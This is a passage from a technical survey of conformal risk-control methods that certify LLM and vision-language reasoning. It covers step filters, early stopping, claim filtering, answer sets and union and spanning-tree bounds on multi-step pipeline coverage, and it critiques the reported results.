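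The loss $L_i(q)$ is 1 if the returned opening of calibration trace $i$ contains an annotated error, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the opening, and an error that has entered it stays there. The loss can therefore switch from 0 to 1 as $q$ rises but never back, which is the condition that conformal risk control requires. CROP picks the largest threshold on a fixed list that satisfies

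$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(q)}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

This is the conformal risk control rule with a maximum loss of 1. With 99 traces and $\alpha = 0.1$, it again allows nine failures, and the chance of an error in the opening of a new trace is at most 10%. The steps can still depend on each other in any way.

If each step depends on the one before it, CROP and the graph filter return the same steps at the same threshold. They differ when reasoning branches. Given the same scores, CROP can often use a looser threshold, because an error enters its output only if every earlier step passes too, while the graph filter requires only the error's ancestors to pass. But CROP also discards every sound step after the first rejection, such as step 3 in the chart trace.

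Cheung and colleagues got the best results from process reward models, which are trained to evaluate individual reasoning steps. In one trace from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model fails to subtract eight lost cards from a total. The step's risk score of 0.473 exceeds the calibrated threshold of 0.156, so CROP returns the two correct steps before it, and a repair model completes the solution correctly. In an example from a dataset of arithmetic expressions, the threshold is 0.995 and a step with a score of 0.959 passes. The scores aren't probabilities of error, and a threshold calibrated on one kind of problem may be useless on another.

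A scorer that separates good steps from bad ones well overall can be a poor choice for CROP, because a false alarm discards the flagged step and every step after it. A false alarm at the first step therefore discards the whole trace. Cheung and colleagues found several cases in which CROP kept less with the scorer that ranked steps better overall, so they recommend comparing scorers by how much is kept after calibration.

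### Retention and repair with CROP

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with an all-or-nothing rule, which either accepts a whole trace or reverts to the question alone. With an allowed error rate of 5%, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on the arithmetic dataset, and the rule kept 95.8%. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% and the rule 77.9%, although the uncertainty is about as large as the difference. CROP returned nothing for 6.4% of GSM8K traces.

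They then gave the results to four models and asked each for a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Repair model | Question only | Full trace | All-or-nothing | CROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 |
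| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 4 E4B | 82.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

CROP had the best results in five of the eight settings. Llama did slightly worse with CROP on both datasets, perhaps because a model from the same family wrote the original traces, and Llama tended to repeat the original wrong answer when it saw part of the trace.

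The gains depend on where CROP stops. Among traces that contained an error and reached a wrong answer, stopping at or before the first error raised repair accuracy by 20 to 22 points compared with giving the model the full trace. When CROP ran past the error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone. The allowed error rate limits how often CROP runs past the error.

### Stopping while the model is still reasoning

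Both methods start only after the trace is finished. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a method that checks the graph as it grows. After each new claim, the system scores the whole graph. Once the score exceeds a calibrated threshold, the system stops and returns the last graph that passed.

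The user can choose "no-false" coverage, which means that the output contains no false claim, or "no-miss" coverage, which means that it contains every true claim but may also include false ones. For the no-false threshold, Wang and colleagues calibrate on the score of each trace's graph at the moment its first false claim enters. They leave out traces without a false claim, so the error rate stays within the limit even among traces that contain an error. This guarantee is stricter than an average over all traces, but it lowers retention somewhat.

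Their proof requires a score that never falls as the graph grows, a condition they call nestedness. Otherwise a graph could cross the threshold and later drop back under it. A learned score has no reason to behave this way, so they add a penalty for size:

$$S(U) = B(U) + \lambda\,|U| .$$

Here $U$ is the graph so far, $|U|$ is its number of claims, and $B(U)$ is a learned risk between 0 and 1. The penalty works if $\lambda$ is at least

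$$\kappa = \sup \frac{\max\{0,\; B(U) - B(U')\}}{|U'| - |U|},$$

the steepest fall in learned risk per added claim, over all possible inputs and all ways in which a graph $U$ can grow into a larger graph $U'$. Nobody can compute this in practice. It can't exceed 1, because $B$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\lambda = 1$ would always be safe. But the penalty would then swamp the learned risk, and the system would stop almost every trace after about the same number of claims.

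Wang and colleagues instead estimate the steepest fall on each calibration trace and set $\lambda$ to a high quantile of these values. A few new traces may still fall more steeply than $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ this way also uses the calibration data twice, which the proof doesn't cover, though tuning one number probably does little harm.

A simpler solution would be to compare the threshold with the highest score so far and calibrate on that same maximum. A running maximum never falls, so it needs no penalty. No-false coverage does not require even this change. The system stops at the first crossing, so it can return a false claim only if the graph passed when that claim entered, and the calibration already controls the score at that point.

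The experiments covered MATH, GSM8K and a set of world-knowledge questions. The table shows averages over 100 random splits with a 90% target.

| Dataset | No-false coverage | Claims kept | No-miss coverage | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% | 89.4% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| World knowledge | 89.9% | 25.3% | 90.0% | 10.3% |

The no-false version discards at least about two thirds of the claims, while the no-miss version removes very little and leaves an average of about half a false claim per graph. The learned score isn't always better than a simple one. Scoring each graph by its riskiest claim kept 35.7% of claims on MATH, slightly more than the learned version, though it kept 18.4% on world knowledge.

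Wang and colleagues motivate the no-miss version by pointing to how many claims the earlier graph filter discarded. On the world-knowledge questions, Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter kept only 17% of claims on average and often none, compared with 80% on MATH. The filter is poorly suited to factual questions. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense, because facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. The no-false version of the new method also discards most claims on the world-knowledge questions, keeping only 25.3% at a 90% target and 13.9% at 95%.

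Wang and colleagues also tested whether stopping early helps a model correct itself. When the graph looked too risky, the model rewrote the current step and continued. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this corrected 43% of wrong answers and made 16% of right answers wrong. When filtering came after the reasoning was finished, the model corrected 12% of wrong answers and made 70% of right answers wrong.

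The paper's conclusion describes the benefit as 18.77% more accurate reasoning, but this number is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers made wrong, averaged over six settings, not a gain in accuracy. At the rates for Llama on GSM8K, a model that was already right more than about 73% of the time would end up with fewer right answers. Wang and colleagues also judge correctness against reference answers obtained through "randomized rethinking", and those answers may be wrong.

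### The misread bar under each method

The table compares all the methods on the chart trace. It uses a threshold of 0.35 for every method, although in practice each would calibrate its own, and it scores a growing graph by its riskiest claim.

| Method | Steps returned | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering each claim separately | 1, 3, 4 | The wrong answer survives without its premise. |
| Coherent factuality | 1, 3 | The 2021 reading survives, so only the 2019 bar needs another look. |
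| CROP | 1 | A repair model must read both bars again. |
| Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning, no-false | 1 | Steps 3 and 4 never get written. |

The graph filter is the most useful of these for a chart, because the two readings are separate branches and a mistake in one is not evidence against the other. CROP's result depends on the arbitrary order of the readings, so if the model had read the 2021 bar first, CROP would have kept that reading too. A graph helps less in many text problems. Of the 50 GSM8K traces that Wang and colleagues examined, 45 were plain chains.

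Stopping early avoids running the later steps and lets the pipeline reread the 2019 bar immediately. But the no-miss version would be a poor choice here because the true claims are steps 1 and 3, and a graph that grows in order can reach step 3 only by including the misreading.

### When the premises come from an image

The definitions carry over to images with little change. The question now includes the chart, so the chart must support any claim about a bar's height. *MM-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about images, similarly requires a valid chain to have both visual support and sound logic. The proofs also carry over, because they treat a trace as a unit and don't depend on where its claims come from.

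Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A calculation is right or wrong, but nearly every reading of an unlabelled bar is slightly off. If annotators marked 41 million as false when the bar is at 40 million, almost every trace would fail at its first reading. Annotators therefore need a tolerance, and they need to decide how much error in the final answer it excuses. A pipeline could instead write the conformal interval into the claim, as in "the 2019 bar is between 38 and 44 million". This claim is true, and the filter could keep what follows from it.

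Rubin-Toles, Cheung, Wang and their colleagues all tested on text alone, but step labels also exist for problems with images. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to such problems in which people marked every wrong step, not only the first. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports 26,950 step labels in the set and uses them to test step scorers. A designer could calibrate CROP on these solutions after deciding how to treat steps marked neutral.

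The main difficulty is the risk score. Asking a model for five more answers exposes occasional calculation errors, but a model that misreads an axis may do so every time. The misreading then appears in all five answers and gets the lowest possible risk score. If this happened in more than a tenth of traces, no usable threshold would meet a 90% target and the filter would return nothing. This is a realistic concern because models misread between 19% and 40% of chart values in the chart extraction tests described earlier.

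Trained step scorers have a similar weakness. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined 57 steps that the VisualPRM scorer had misjudged. In 20 of them, the scorer did not detect that the step misdescribed the image. Another 19 were opening steps, which tend to receive bad scores even though they often only restate the problem. Bad scores on opening steps would be especially damaging for CROP, which returns nothing if the first step fails.

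*Grounding the Score* (2026) traces the first fault to scorers that judge each step as if its visual premises were reliable. It proposes listing the visual facts that each step relies on, extracting structured evidence from the image once, and adjusting the step's score according to how well the two agree. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests whether scorers detect perception errors, using 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and 1,000 copies with one subtle change. Better scores would let a filter keep more of the reasoning at the same error rate.

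### Regenerating after an error

After discarding the doubtful part of its reasoning, a pipeline can try to replace it. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) present a system that checks each statement as a model writes it. When a statement looks invalid, the system keeps the statements before it and generates a new continuation. They report 50.1% correct answers on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. The share of scientifically valid reasoning rose from 76.8% to 91.7%.

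The cause of the improvement is unclear. The system uses a different base model, Doubao, but in the ablation table, the version without the method has exactly the same scores as GPT-4. Removing the dependency graph from the complete system improved both measures, to 53.1% correct and 92.1% valid, so the graph didn't help on these problems.

The theory adds little to coherent factuality. The proof largely repeats that of Rubin-Toles and colleagues and assumes that the final graphs are exchangeable. This is reasonable if every calibration problem goes through the same loop with the same fixed settings. But if the calibrated threshold also decides when to regenerate, changing the threshold changes the traces used to calibrate it. Mo and colleagues also state as a theorem that everything before the first detected violation is sound. Their proof assumes that any statement that passes the check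 is valid, but a statement based on a misread bar can also pass if its risk score is low.

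## Calibrating only what the user receives

Filters on written reasoning need people or programs to label the steps of every calibration trace. But someone who asks how much sales rose usually acts on the answer without reading the steps. A designer can therefore treat the whole pipeline as a black box and calibrate only its outputs by comparing them with known answers.

The guarantee then covers the event the user relies on. Each run again gives a single score, so dependence between steps no longer matters and the error budget doesn't have to be divided among them. A misread label doesn't count as an error if it doesn't affect the answer. The planner can write a new program for every question, as long as the calibration questions go through the same system. Labeling calibration data is also cheaper, since a company that has already checked a few hundred answers has a calibration set.

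The drawback is that the guarantee doesn't show where mistakes occur, and a right answer can rest on wrong readings. Suppose the chart parser misplaces the bottom of the axis and reads the two bars as 43 and 58 million instead of 40 and 55 million. The difference is still 15 million, so the run counts as a success in calibration. If the user then asks for the growth rate, the same readings give 34.9% instead of 37.5%.

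### Ranking answers by how often they recur

Mouzouni's method requires only several answers from the system to the same question, ten in the main experiments. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0", and ranks the groups by frequency. A calibration question's score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. If ten runs on the smudged chart give 24 million six times, 15 million three times and 14 million once, the score is 2 because 15 million is the first acceptable answer. The usual rank rule turns these scores into a threshold $\hat M$, and for a new question the system returns the $\hat M$ most frequent answers.

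Sometimes none of the ten runs produces an acceptable answer. The method therefore adds a warning, "none of these", after the last distinct answer. With $R$ distinct answers, the score is

$$\bar s = \min\{\text{rank of the first acceptable answer},\; R + 1\},$$

where an answer that never appeared has infinite rank. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the returned set contains an acceptable answer or the warning.

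The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a 90% target.

| Benchmark | Answers kept | Sets with an acceptable answer | Counting warnings | Sets with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA (open questions) | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 2 | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 2 | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
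| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

On the last three benchmarks, the system meets the target only because warnings count toward it. Keeping more answers wouldn't help much. On 26.8% of HumanEval problems, for example, GPT-4.1 produced no working program in 20 attempts. The warnings are also uninformative. When all ten runs agree, the list is one answer followed by the warning, so a threshold of 2 attaches a warning to every unanimous answer, right or wrong. Mouzouni acknowledges the warning is "blunt".

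Mouzouni also gives each system a reliability level for each task, which is the number of calibration questions with an acceptable top answer, divided by $n+1$. GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on GSM8K (474 out of 501), nearly the same number that an ordinary accuracy test of the majority answer would give. These levels are estimates, and Mouzouni's 95% lower bounds are 1.5 to 8.5 points below them. The levels also apply to the most frequent of ten answers. A user who runs GPT-4.1 once on a GSM8K question gets a right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the majority answer.

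Across five models, the levels range from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. The highest figure is the least trustworthy because GPT-4.1 graded its own TruthfulQA answers without reference answers. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-4.1 approved 77% to 94% of its own wrong answers when used as a judge in a single call.

Set size is a poor way to compare systems. On MMLU, Llama 4 Maverick has a lower reliability level than Mistral Small (66.7% against 77.8%) but returns smaller sets (1.12 answers on average, against 1.32). A system that repeats the same wrong answer produces few alternatives to put in a set.

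Repeated sampling therefore can't expose a misread axis that recurs in every run, and risk scores based on alternative answers have the same weakness. Calibration accounts for how often this happens on average but can't identify the affected chart. Mouzouni tested only text questions with single-turn models, so the method's usefulness for multimodal pipelines is still unmeasured. It would also take a lot of compute, since each prediction set needs ten complete pipeline runs. Stopping early doesn't solve this, because Mouzouni's certified stopping rule needs at least 53 runs even when all of them agree.

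### Testing each detail of a description

Some outputs are too long to judge as simply right or wrong. A description of a photograph may contain ten details, two of them false. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented ConfLVLM, which adapts Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter to images and removes unreliable details from such descriptions.

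ConfLVLM splits the description into short claims and treats each as a hypothesis to test against the image. It scores every claim, keeps those above a threshold $\tau$, and has a language model merge them into a new description. The designer chooses a loss $\mathcal L$ that adds up the errors in a description. For photographs, each claim with an invented or misidentified object adds 3, and every other type of error adds 1. The guarantee is

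$$P\big(\mathcal L(\text{kept claims}) \le \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the tolerated loss. To find the threshold, ConfLVLM computes for each calibration image the lowest cut-off that brings the loss down to $\lambda$, then applies the usual rank rule to these cut-offs. The theorem covers the list of kept claims. If the language model adds something false while merging them, the guarantee doesn't apply to the addition.

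Li and colleagues tried two kinds of scores. Internal scores use the probability the vision-language model assigns to the words of a claim with the image, the probability without it, or the ratio of the two. The ratio is meant to detect claims that the model generates from language patterns regardless of the image. External scores come from a smaller model such as CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image.

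They tested the method on 500 COCO photographs, using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing in each of 50 random splits. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,182 claims. The table shows results with CLIP scores, no errors tolerated and a 90% target. The last column is derived from the paper's detection scores.

| Model | Descriptions with an error, before | After | False claims removed | Removed claims that were false |
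|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

The paper's abstract, including the version Li and colleagues published at the language-processing conference EMNLP, reports that the error rate of claims fell from 87.8% to 10.0%. In the results, these figures are the shares of descriptions that contain at least one error, so the original claims were far more reliable than the abstract suggests.

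The filter meets its target mostly by deleting true claims. For GPT-4o-mini, about 19 of every 20 removed claims were true. The filter also leaves many descriptions empty, and an empty description counts as error-free. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that ConfLVLM removed every claim from 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. If 10.2% of all descriptions contain an error and only 43% contain any text, about 24% of the descriptions a user can read contain an error.

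A higher tolerance preserves more text. On chest X-rays, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 3 more than halved the share of empty reports from MAIRA-2, a radiology model. However, a claim that contradicts the radiologist's report adds 3 to the loss in this test, so the looser guarantee allows one such contradiction per report. The guarantee doesn't cover omissions, so a report that fails to mention a tumour can have a loss of zero.

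### Asking the model about its own claims

IntroConformal uses the same kind of filter but takes its scores from the model that wrote the description. Its first score measures how stable the model's internal representation of each word is from layer to layer. A neural network processes each word in successive layers, and earlier research had linked false statements to shifts in the last few. Atabuzzaman and colleagues average each word's representation over the last four layers and over the eight before them, then measure how similar the two averages are. A claim's score is the mean similarity across its words.

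Their second score is simpler. They show the model the image and a claim, ask whether the claim is true, and compute

$$S_{\text{prob}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

from the probabilities of the two possible answers. For a photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5 had written that each was holding a bat. When asked, it gave this false claim a score of 0.619, well below the calibrated threshold of 0.940. The true claim that the picture shows three players scored 0.955 and survived. In another photograph, the filter removed a real wine glass with a score of 0.927.

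The table compares the scores on COCO photographs. "Ranking" is the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5: ranking | LLaVA-1.5: empty | Llama-3.2: ranking | Llama-3.2: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConfLVLM) | 63% | 57% | 52% | 51% |
| Probability of the claim's words | 61% | 74% | 53% | 64% |
| Internal stability | 56% | 64% | 49% | 73% |
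| Yes/no probability | 82% | 25% | 72% | 13% |

Internal stability is barely informative, and for Llama-3.2 it ranks claims slightly worse than chance. The yes/no question works much better, but on LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions of birds, cars and dogs, it left 78% of responses empty, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM.

IntroConformal and ConfLVLM control different errors, so comparing them requires care. IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims among those kept, so one false claim among ten counts as 0.1, while ConfLVLM at zero tolerance counts it as a complete failure. Atabuzzaman and colleagues nevertheless list both error rates in one column. The only comparable figure they give is for LLaVA-1.5, where all kept claims were true in 91% of responses with the yes/no score and 90% with ConfLVLM. The yes/no score also left far fewer responses empty, so its advantage for this model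 appears to be real.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the 10% target. IntroConformal uses Learn Then Test with 400 calibration images and corrects for testing up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. After this correction, the guaranteed limit on average error is 17%, with 90% probability over the calibration data. Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that at least 83% of kept claims are true on average, but this average counts empty responses as having zero error. If a quarter of responses are empty, the limit for the others is about 23%. Measured error for LLaVA-1.5 was much lower, at 5.4% including empty responses.

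The proof also has a gap, because its correction for multiple tests assumes a list of candidate thresholds fixed in advance, but the thresholds used are the scores of the calibration claims. A fixed list of 100 thresholds would close the gap and lower the guaranteed limit to about 14%.

Both methods certify agreement with their labels, which come mainly from other AI models. Random labelling mistakes make the filter stricter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the calibration labels, the share of empty responses rose from 25% to 77%, and the error fell below 0.1%. A labelling model that consistently overlooks one kind of error would be more dangerous, because the filter could let that error through.

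### Returning the reasoning with the answer

One way to deal with right answers that rest on wrong reasoning is to include the reasoning in the output. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that calibrating the answer alone can't guarantee that valid reasoning supports it, though they don't measure how often the reasoning is invalid. Their method, CoRAP, returns a set of responses to a question about an image, each with its reasoning and answer.

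CoRAP samples up to 16 responses one at a time and uses three thresholds:

- $\lambda_1$ is the minimum quality for a response to enter the set, where quality is the average log-probability of its words.
- $\lambda_2$ is the quality that the best response in the set must reach before sampling can stop.
- $\lambda_3$ is the minimum probability that the model must give to the best response's answer after reading its reasoning, also before sampling can stop.

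The third threshold applies to the model's own estimate of whether the answer fits the reasoning. A model that has misread both bars can still assign high confidence to 58 − 43 = 15, so this check would not catch the misplaced axis.

Calibration uses a loss that requires the right answer and acceptable reasoning in the same response. For a set $C$ and true answer $y$,

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if some } (\hat r, \hat y) \in C \text{ has } V(\hat r) = 1 \text{ and } \hat y = y, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

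where $V$ is 1 if the reasoning $\hat r$ is "admitted". A set with good reasoning in one response and the right answer only in another therefore fails. CoRAP tests combinations of the three thresholds with Learn Then Test and picks the one with the smallest sets among those that pass. If none passes, it abstains.

The guarantee has two levels of probability. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the calibration data yield thresholds for which the chance of failure on a new question is at most $\alpha$. Li, Zhao and Huai use "two-level guarantee" for a different theorem, about which training examples, and which steps within them, are enough for the model to cover a question it had missed. That theorem assumes that the contributions of separate examples roughly add up.

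The experiments used 1,500 calibration questions and 100 test questions, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ by default. On CLEVR-Math, which asks for arithmetic about pictures of geometric objects, CoRAP returned an average of 2.76 responses with a small model called LMM-R1 and an allowed failure rate of 40%, while an earlier method, CP-Router, returned 5.00. With the larger R1-Onevision and an allowed failure rate of 70%, CoRAP averaged 1.18 responses and CP-Router 2.58. CoRAP's average failure rates stayed within the limits, but CP-Router's often exceeded them, as it wasn't designed for this loss.

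These limits are very loose. All the main tests allowed failure rates between 30% and 80%, so the results don't show how large the sets would be at the 90% coverage common elsewhere. Even with these limits, LMM-R1 needed about six responses per question on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions. The user would have to read all six without knowing which one combines the right answer with good reasoning. The evidence for the outer level is also limited. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the reported success rate was 0.875 on both datasets, which corresponds to seven of the eight trials.

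### Who decides that reasoning is admitted

In these experiments, CoRAP admits reasoning that has a ROUGE-L score above 0.2 against a reference explanation. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. Suppose the reference for the sales chart is "The 2019 bar is 40 million and the 2021 bar is 55 million, so sales rose by 15 million." A response that replaces 40 with 43 and 55 with 58 shares 17 of the 19 words and scores 0.89. It also has the right answer, so CoRAP would count it as a success even though both readings are wrong. A sound explanation worded very differently from the reference could fail.

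The theorem holds for any fixed rule $V$, and Li, Zhao and Huai note that other verifiers could replace theirs. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the verifier. Even word matching requires a reference explanation for every calibration question, which reduces the labelling advantage of a closed box. If people judged the reasoning instead, they might have to check up to 16 responses for each of the 1,500 calibration questions, or 24,000 in all.

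## Whether guarantees for single steps add up when errors are correlated

A designer who calibrates each step, not only the final output, can see which steps are uncertain but must still work out how often every step's prediction set contains the correct answer in the same run. That rate depends on whether the sets tend to miss on the same charts, which calibrating each step separately doesn't measure.

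### Four steps at 90%

Suppose each of the four steps in the chart pipeline misses the true output on exactly 10 of 100 charts. If all four miss on the same 10 charts, perhaps because those are blurred photographs, the other 90 charts have no misses. If each step misses on a different 10 charts, only 60 charts have no misses. If the misses are independent, about 65.6 charts have none (0.9⁴ = 65.6%). Each step has 90% coverage in all three cases, so checking the coverage of each step would not distinguish them.

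For $K$ steps with coverages $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the general limits are

$$\max\Big\{0,\; 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - c_k)\Big\} \;\le\; P(\text{all steps covered}) \;\le\; \min_k c_k .$$

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that these limits are the tightest that the coverages alone can give, because some pipeline reaches each of them. A pipeline reaches the upper limit if one random number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides the whole run and step $k$ succeeds whenever $U$ is below $c_k$. In the chart example, a pipeline reaches the lower limit if no two steps miss in the same run. This happens, for example, if the label step misses when $U$ is below 0.1, the locating step misses when $U$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

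The independent case is 5.6 points above the worst case and 24.4 points below the best, so assuming independence at these rates can overstate reliability slightly or understate it by much more. Steps that read the same image probably fail together to some extent, since blur or clutter affects all of them.

Each stage of Kotte's three-stage text pipeline was calibrated at 90%. If the stages' errors were independent, joint coverage would be 72.9%, but it was measured at 86.5%. In a breakdown by difficulty, every failure was in the fifth of the sentences on which the name finder was least confident. Either the other two stages missed only on those sentences, or they hardly missed at all. The published figures don't show which, and the published scores measure confidence, so the stages may share low confidence more than they share errors.

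### What a divided error budget costs

The lower limit is the union bound written in terms of coverage. Adding up the steps' miss rates counts a run once for every step that misses, so the sum is at least the share of failed runs. Dividing a joint budget of $\alpha$ equally therefore allows each of the $K$ steps a miss rate of $\alpha/K$, which is the earlier 2.5% for four steps and a 10% budget.

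Stricter coverage makes the sets larger. With 99 calibration charts, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 98th, which is the second largest. If the value step's errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of ±3 million grows to ±4.1 million. If large errors are more common, as in a Laplace distribution, it grows to ±4.8 million. The label step also has to keep less likely strings in its set.

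More of this extra width is wasted when the steps' misses overlap more. Four independent steps with 97.5% coverage each have a joint coverage of 90.4%, only 0.4 points above the 90% that the union bound guarantees. If the four steps always miss together, joint coverage is 97.5%, which is 7.5 points above the guarantee. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) likewise finds that the gain from calibrating jointly grows with the dependence. The maximum-score method described earlier obtains this gain by calibrating on whole runs.

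In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studies already calibrated steps that can't be recalibrated together, for instance because different vendors supply them. In the two-step test pipeline, a language model sorts network traffic into five categories, then assigns an attack to one of four variants. Li warns that dividing the error budget between steps produces large sets and sends too many cases to human analysts, but the experiments don't show this effect. The fine-tuned models were almost always right, so fewer than 0.1% of the sets had more than one member. About 4% were empty, which counts as a miss. Li also tried a version that judges the first step by its best guess and only the second by its conformal set. It covered slightly more runs (94.3%, against 92.7%), but it has no guarantee. Models that misread a fifth or more of a chart's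 values would need much larger sets to lower the miss rate.

### When coverages can be multiplied

Multiplying the four coverages of 90% gives 65.6%, which looks like a slightly better guarantee than 60%. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{all covered}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{step } k \text{ covered} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, k-1 \text{ covered}),$$

so the product is valid if each step keeps its promised coverage among the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. Ordinary conformal prediction promises coverage only among all runs. In the example where each step misses on a different 10 charts, the locating step covers 90 of 100 charts overall but only 80 of the 90 that the label step covered, or 88.9%. The next two conditional coverages are 87.5% and 85.7%, and the product of all four is 60%.

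In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) multiply the coverages of two steps without checking how their errors are correlated. Their method builds a set of possible labels for an object in a photograph, then uses that set to choose how wide the margins of the object's box must be. They argue that the two guarantees are conditionally independent because they come from separate conformal procedures. But separate procedures can still have correlated errors, and the product overstates joint coverage if both steps miss on the same object less often than they would if they were independent. The difference is small here. With miss rates of 1% for labels and 10% for boxes, the product is 89.1%, while the union bound, which doesn't require independence, gives 89%.

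A designer could obtain the conditional guarantee by calibrating each step on a fresh batch of runs, keeping only the runs in which the earlier steps succeeded. For a 90% joint target over four steps, this would raise the allowed miss rate per step only from 2.5% to 2.6%, which hardly justifies the extra labelling.

### The exact answer for two steps

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that two steps miss, and $q_{12}$ the chance that both miss in the same run. Then

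$$P(\text{at least one misses}) = p_1 + p_2 - q_{12},$$

because the sum counts the runs with two misses twice. The correlation $\rho$ between the misses, each recorded as 1 or 0, determines the overlap:

$$q_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two steps each miss in 5% of runs and their misses have a correlation of 0.298, Li's average at a joint budget of 10%, both miss in 0.25% + 0.298 × 4.75%, or about 1.7%, of runs. At least one step then misses in 8.3% of runs, compared with 9.75% under independence and the union bound of 10%.

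The identity is exact for the true correlation, but an estimate from data can be too high, which makes the calculated failure rate too low. Plugging an estimate into the formula therefore doesn't give a guarantee. Li recommends computing a lower confidence limit for the overlap itself. An overlap is a simple proportion, so exact limits exist even when misses are rare.

### Why the formula fails for three steps

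With three steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the miss rates gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, which is useless as a safety guarantee. Suppose all three steps miss on the same 10 charts out of 100. The miss rates add up to 30%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 10%. The sum counts each bad chart three times, and the formula then subtracts it three times. The full formula corrects this by adding back the triple overlap.

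The formula's error grows with the number of steps because the number of pairs increases, from six for four steps to 28 for eight. For a correlation of 0.298 and a total budget of 10%, Li calculates that the formula's estimate of the chain's failure probability reaches zero at eight steps.

A valid bound subtracts fewer overlaps. Connect the $K$ steps with $K-1$ links so that every step is reachable and there are no loops, an arrangement called a spanning tree. For any such tree $T$,

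$$P(\text{at least one misses}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k - \sum_{(i,j) \in T} q_{ij} .$$

The proof arranges the steps in a tree, with any step as the root, and orders them so that each comes after its parent. It counts each failed run once, at the first miss in this order. The root is the first to miss with probability $p_{\text{root}}$. Any other step $k$ can be the first to miss only if its parent succeeds, so the probability that it is first is at most $p_k$ minus the probability that both miss. Adding these terms gives the upper bound on the probability that a run fails.

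In the chart pipeline, the links could run from labels to location, from location to value, and from value to subtraction. With miss rates of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.298 between every pair, each overlap is 0.79%. Subtracting the overlaps for these three links lowers the bound from 10% to 7.6%, while subtracting all six overlaps would give an unjustified 5.3%. If some pairs overlap more than others, the tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest bound. Li shows that the bound still holds if the tree is chosen after seeing the data, provided that the confidence limits hold for all pairs at once.

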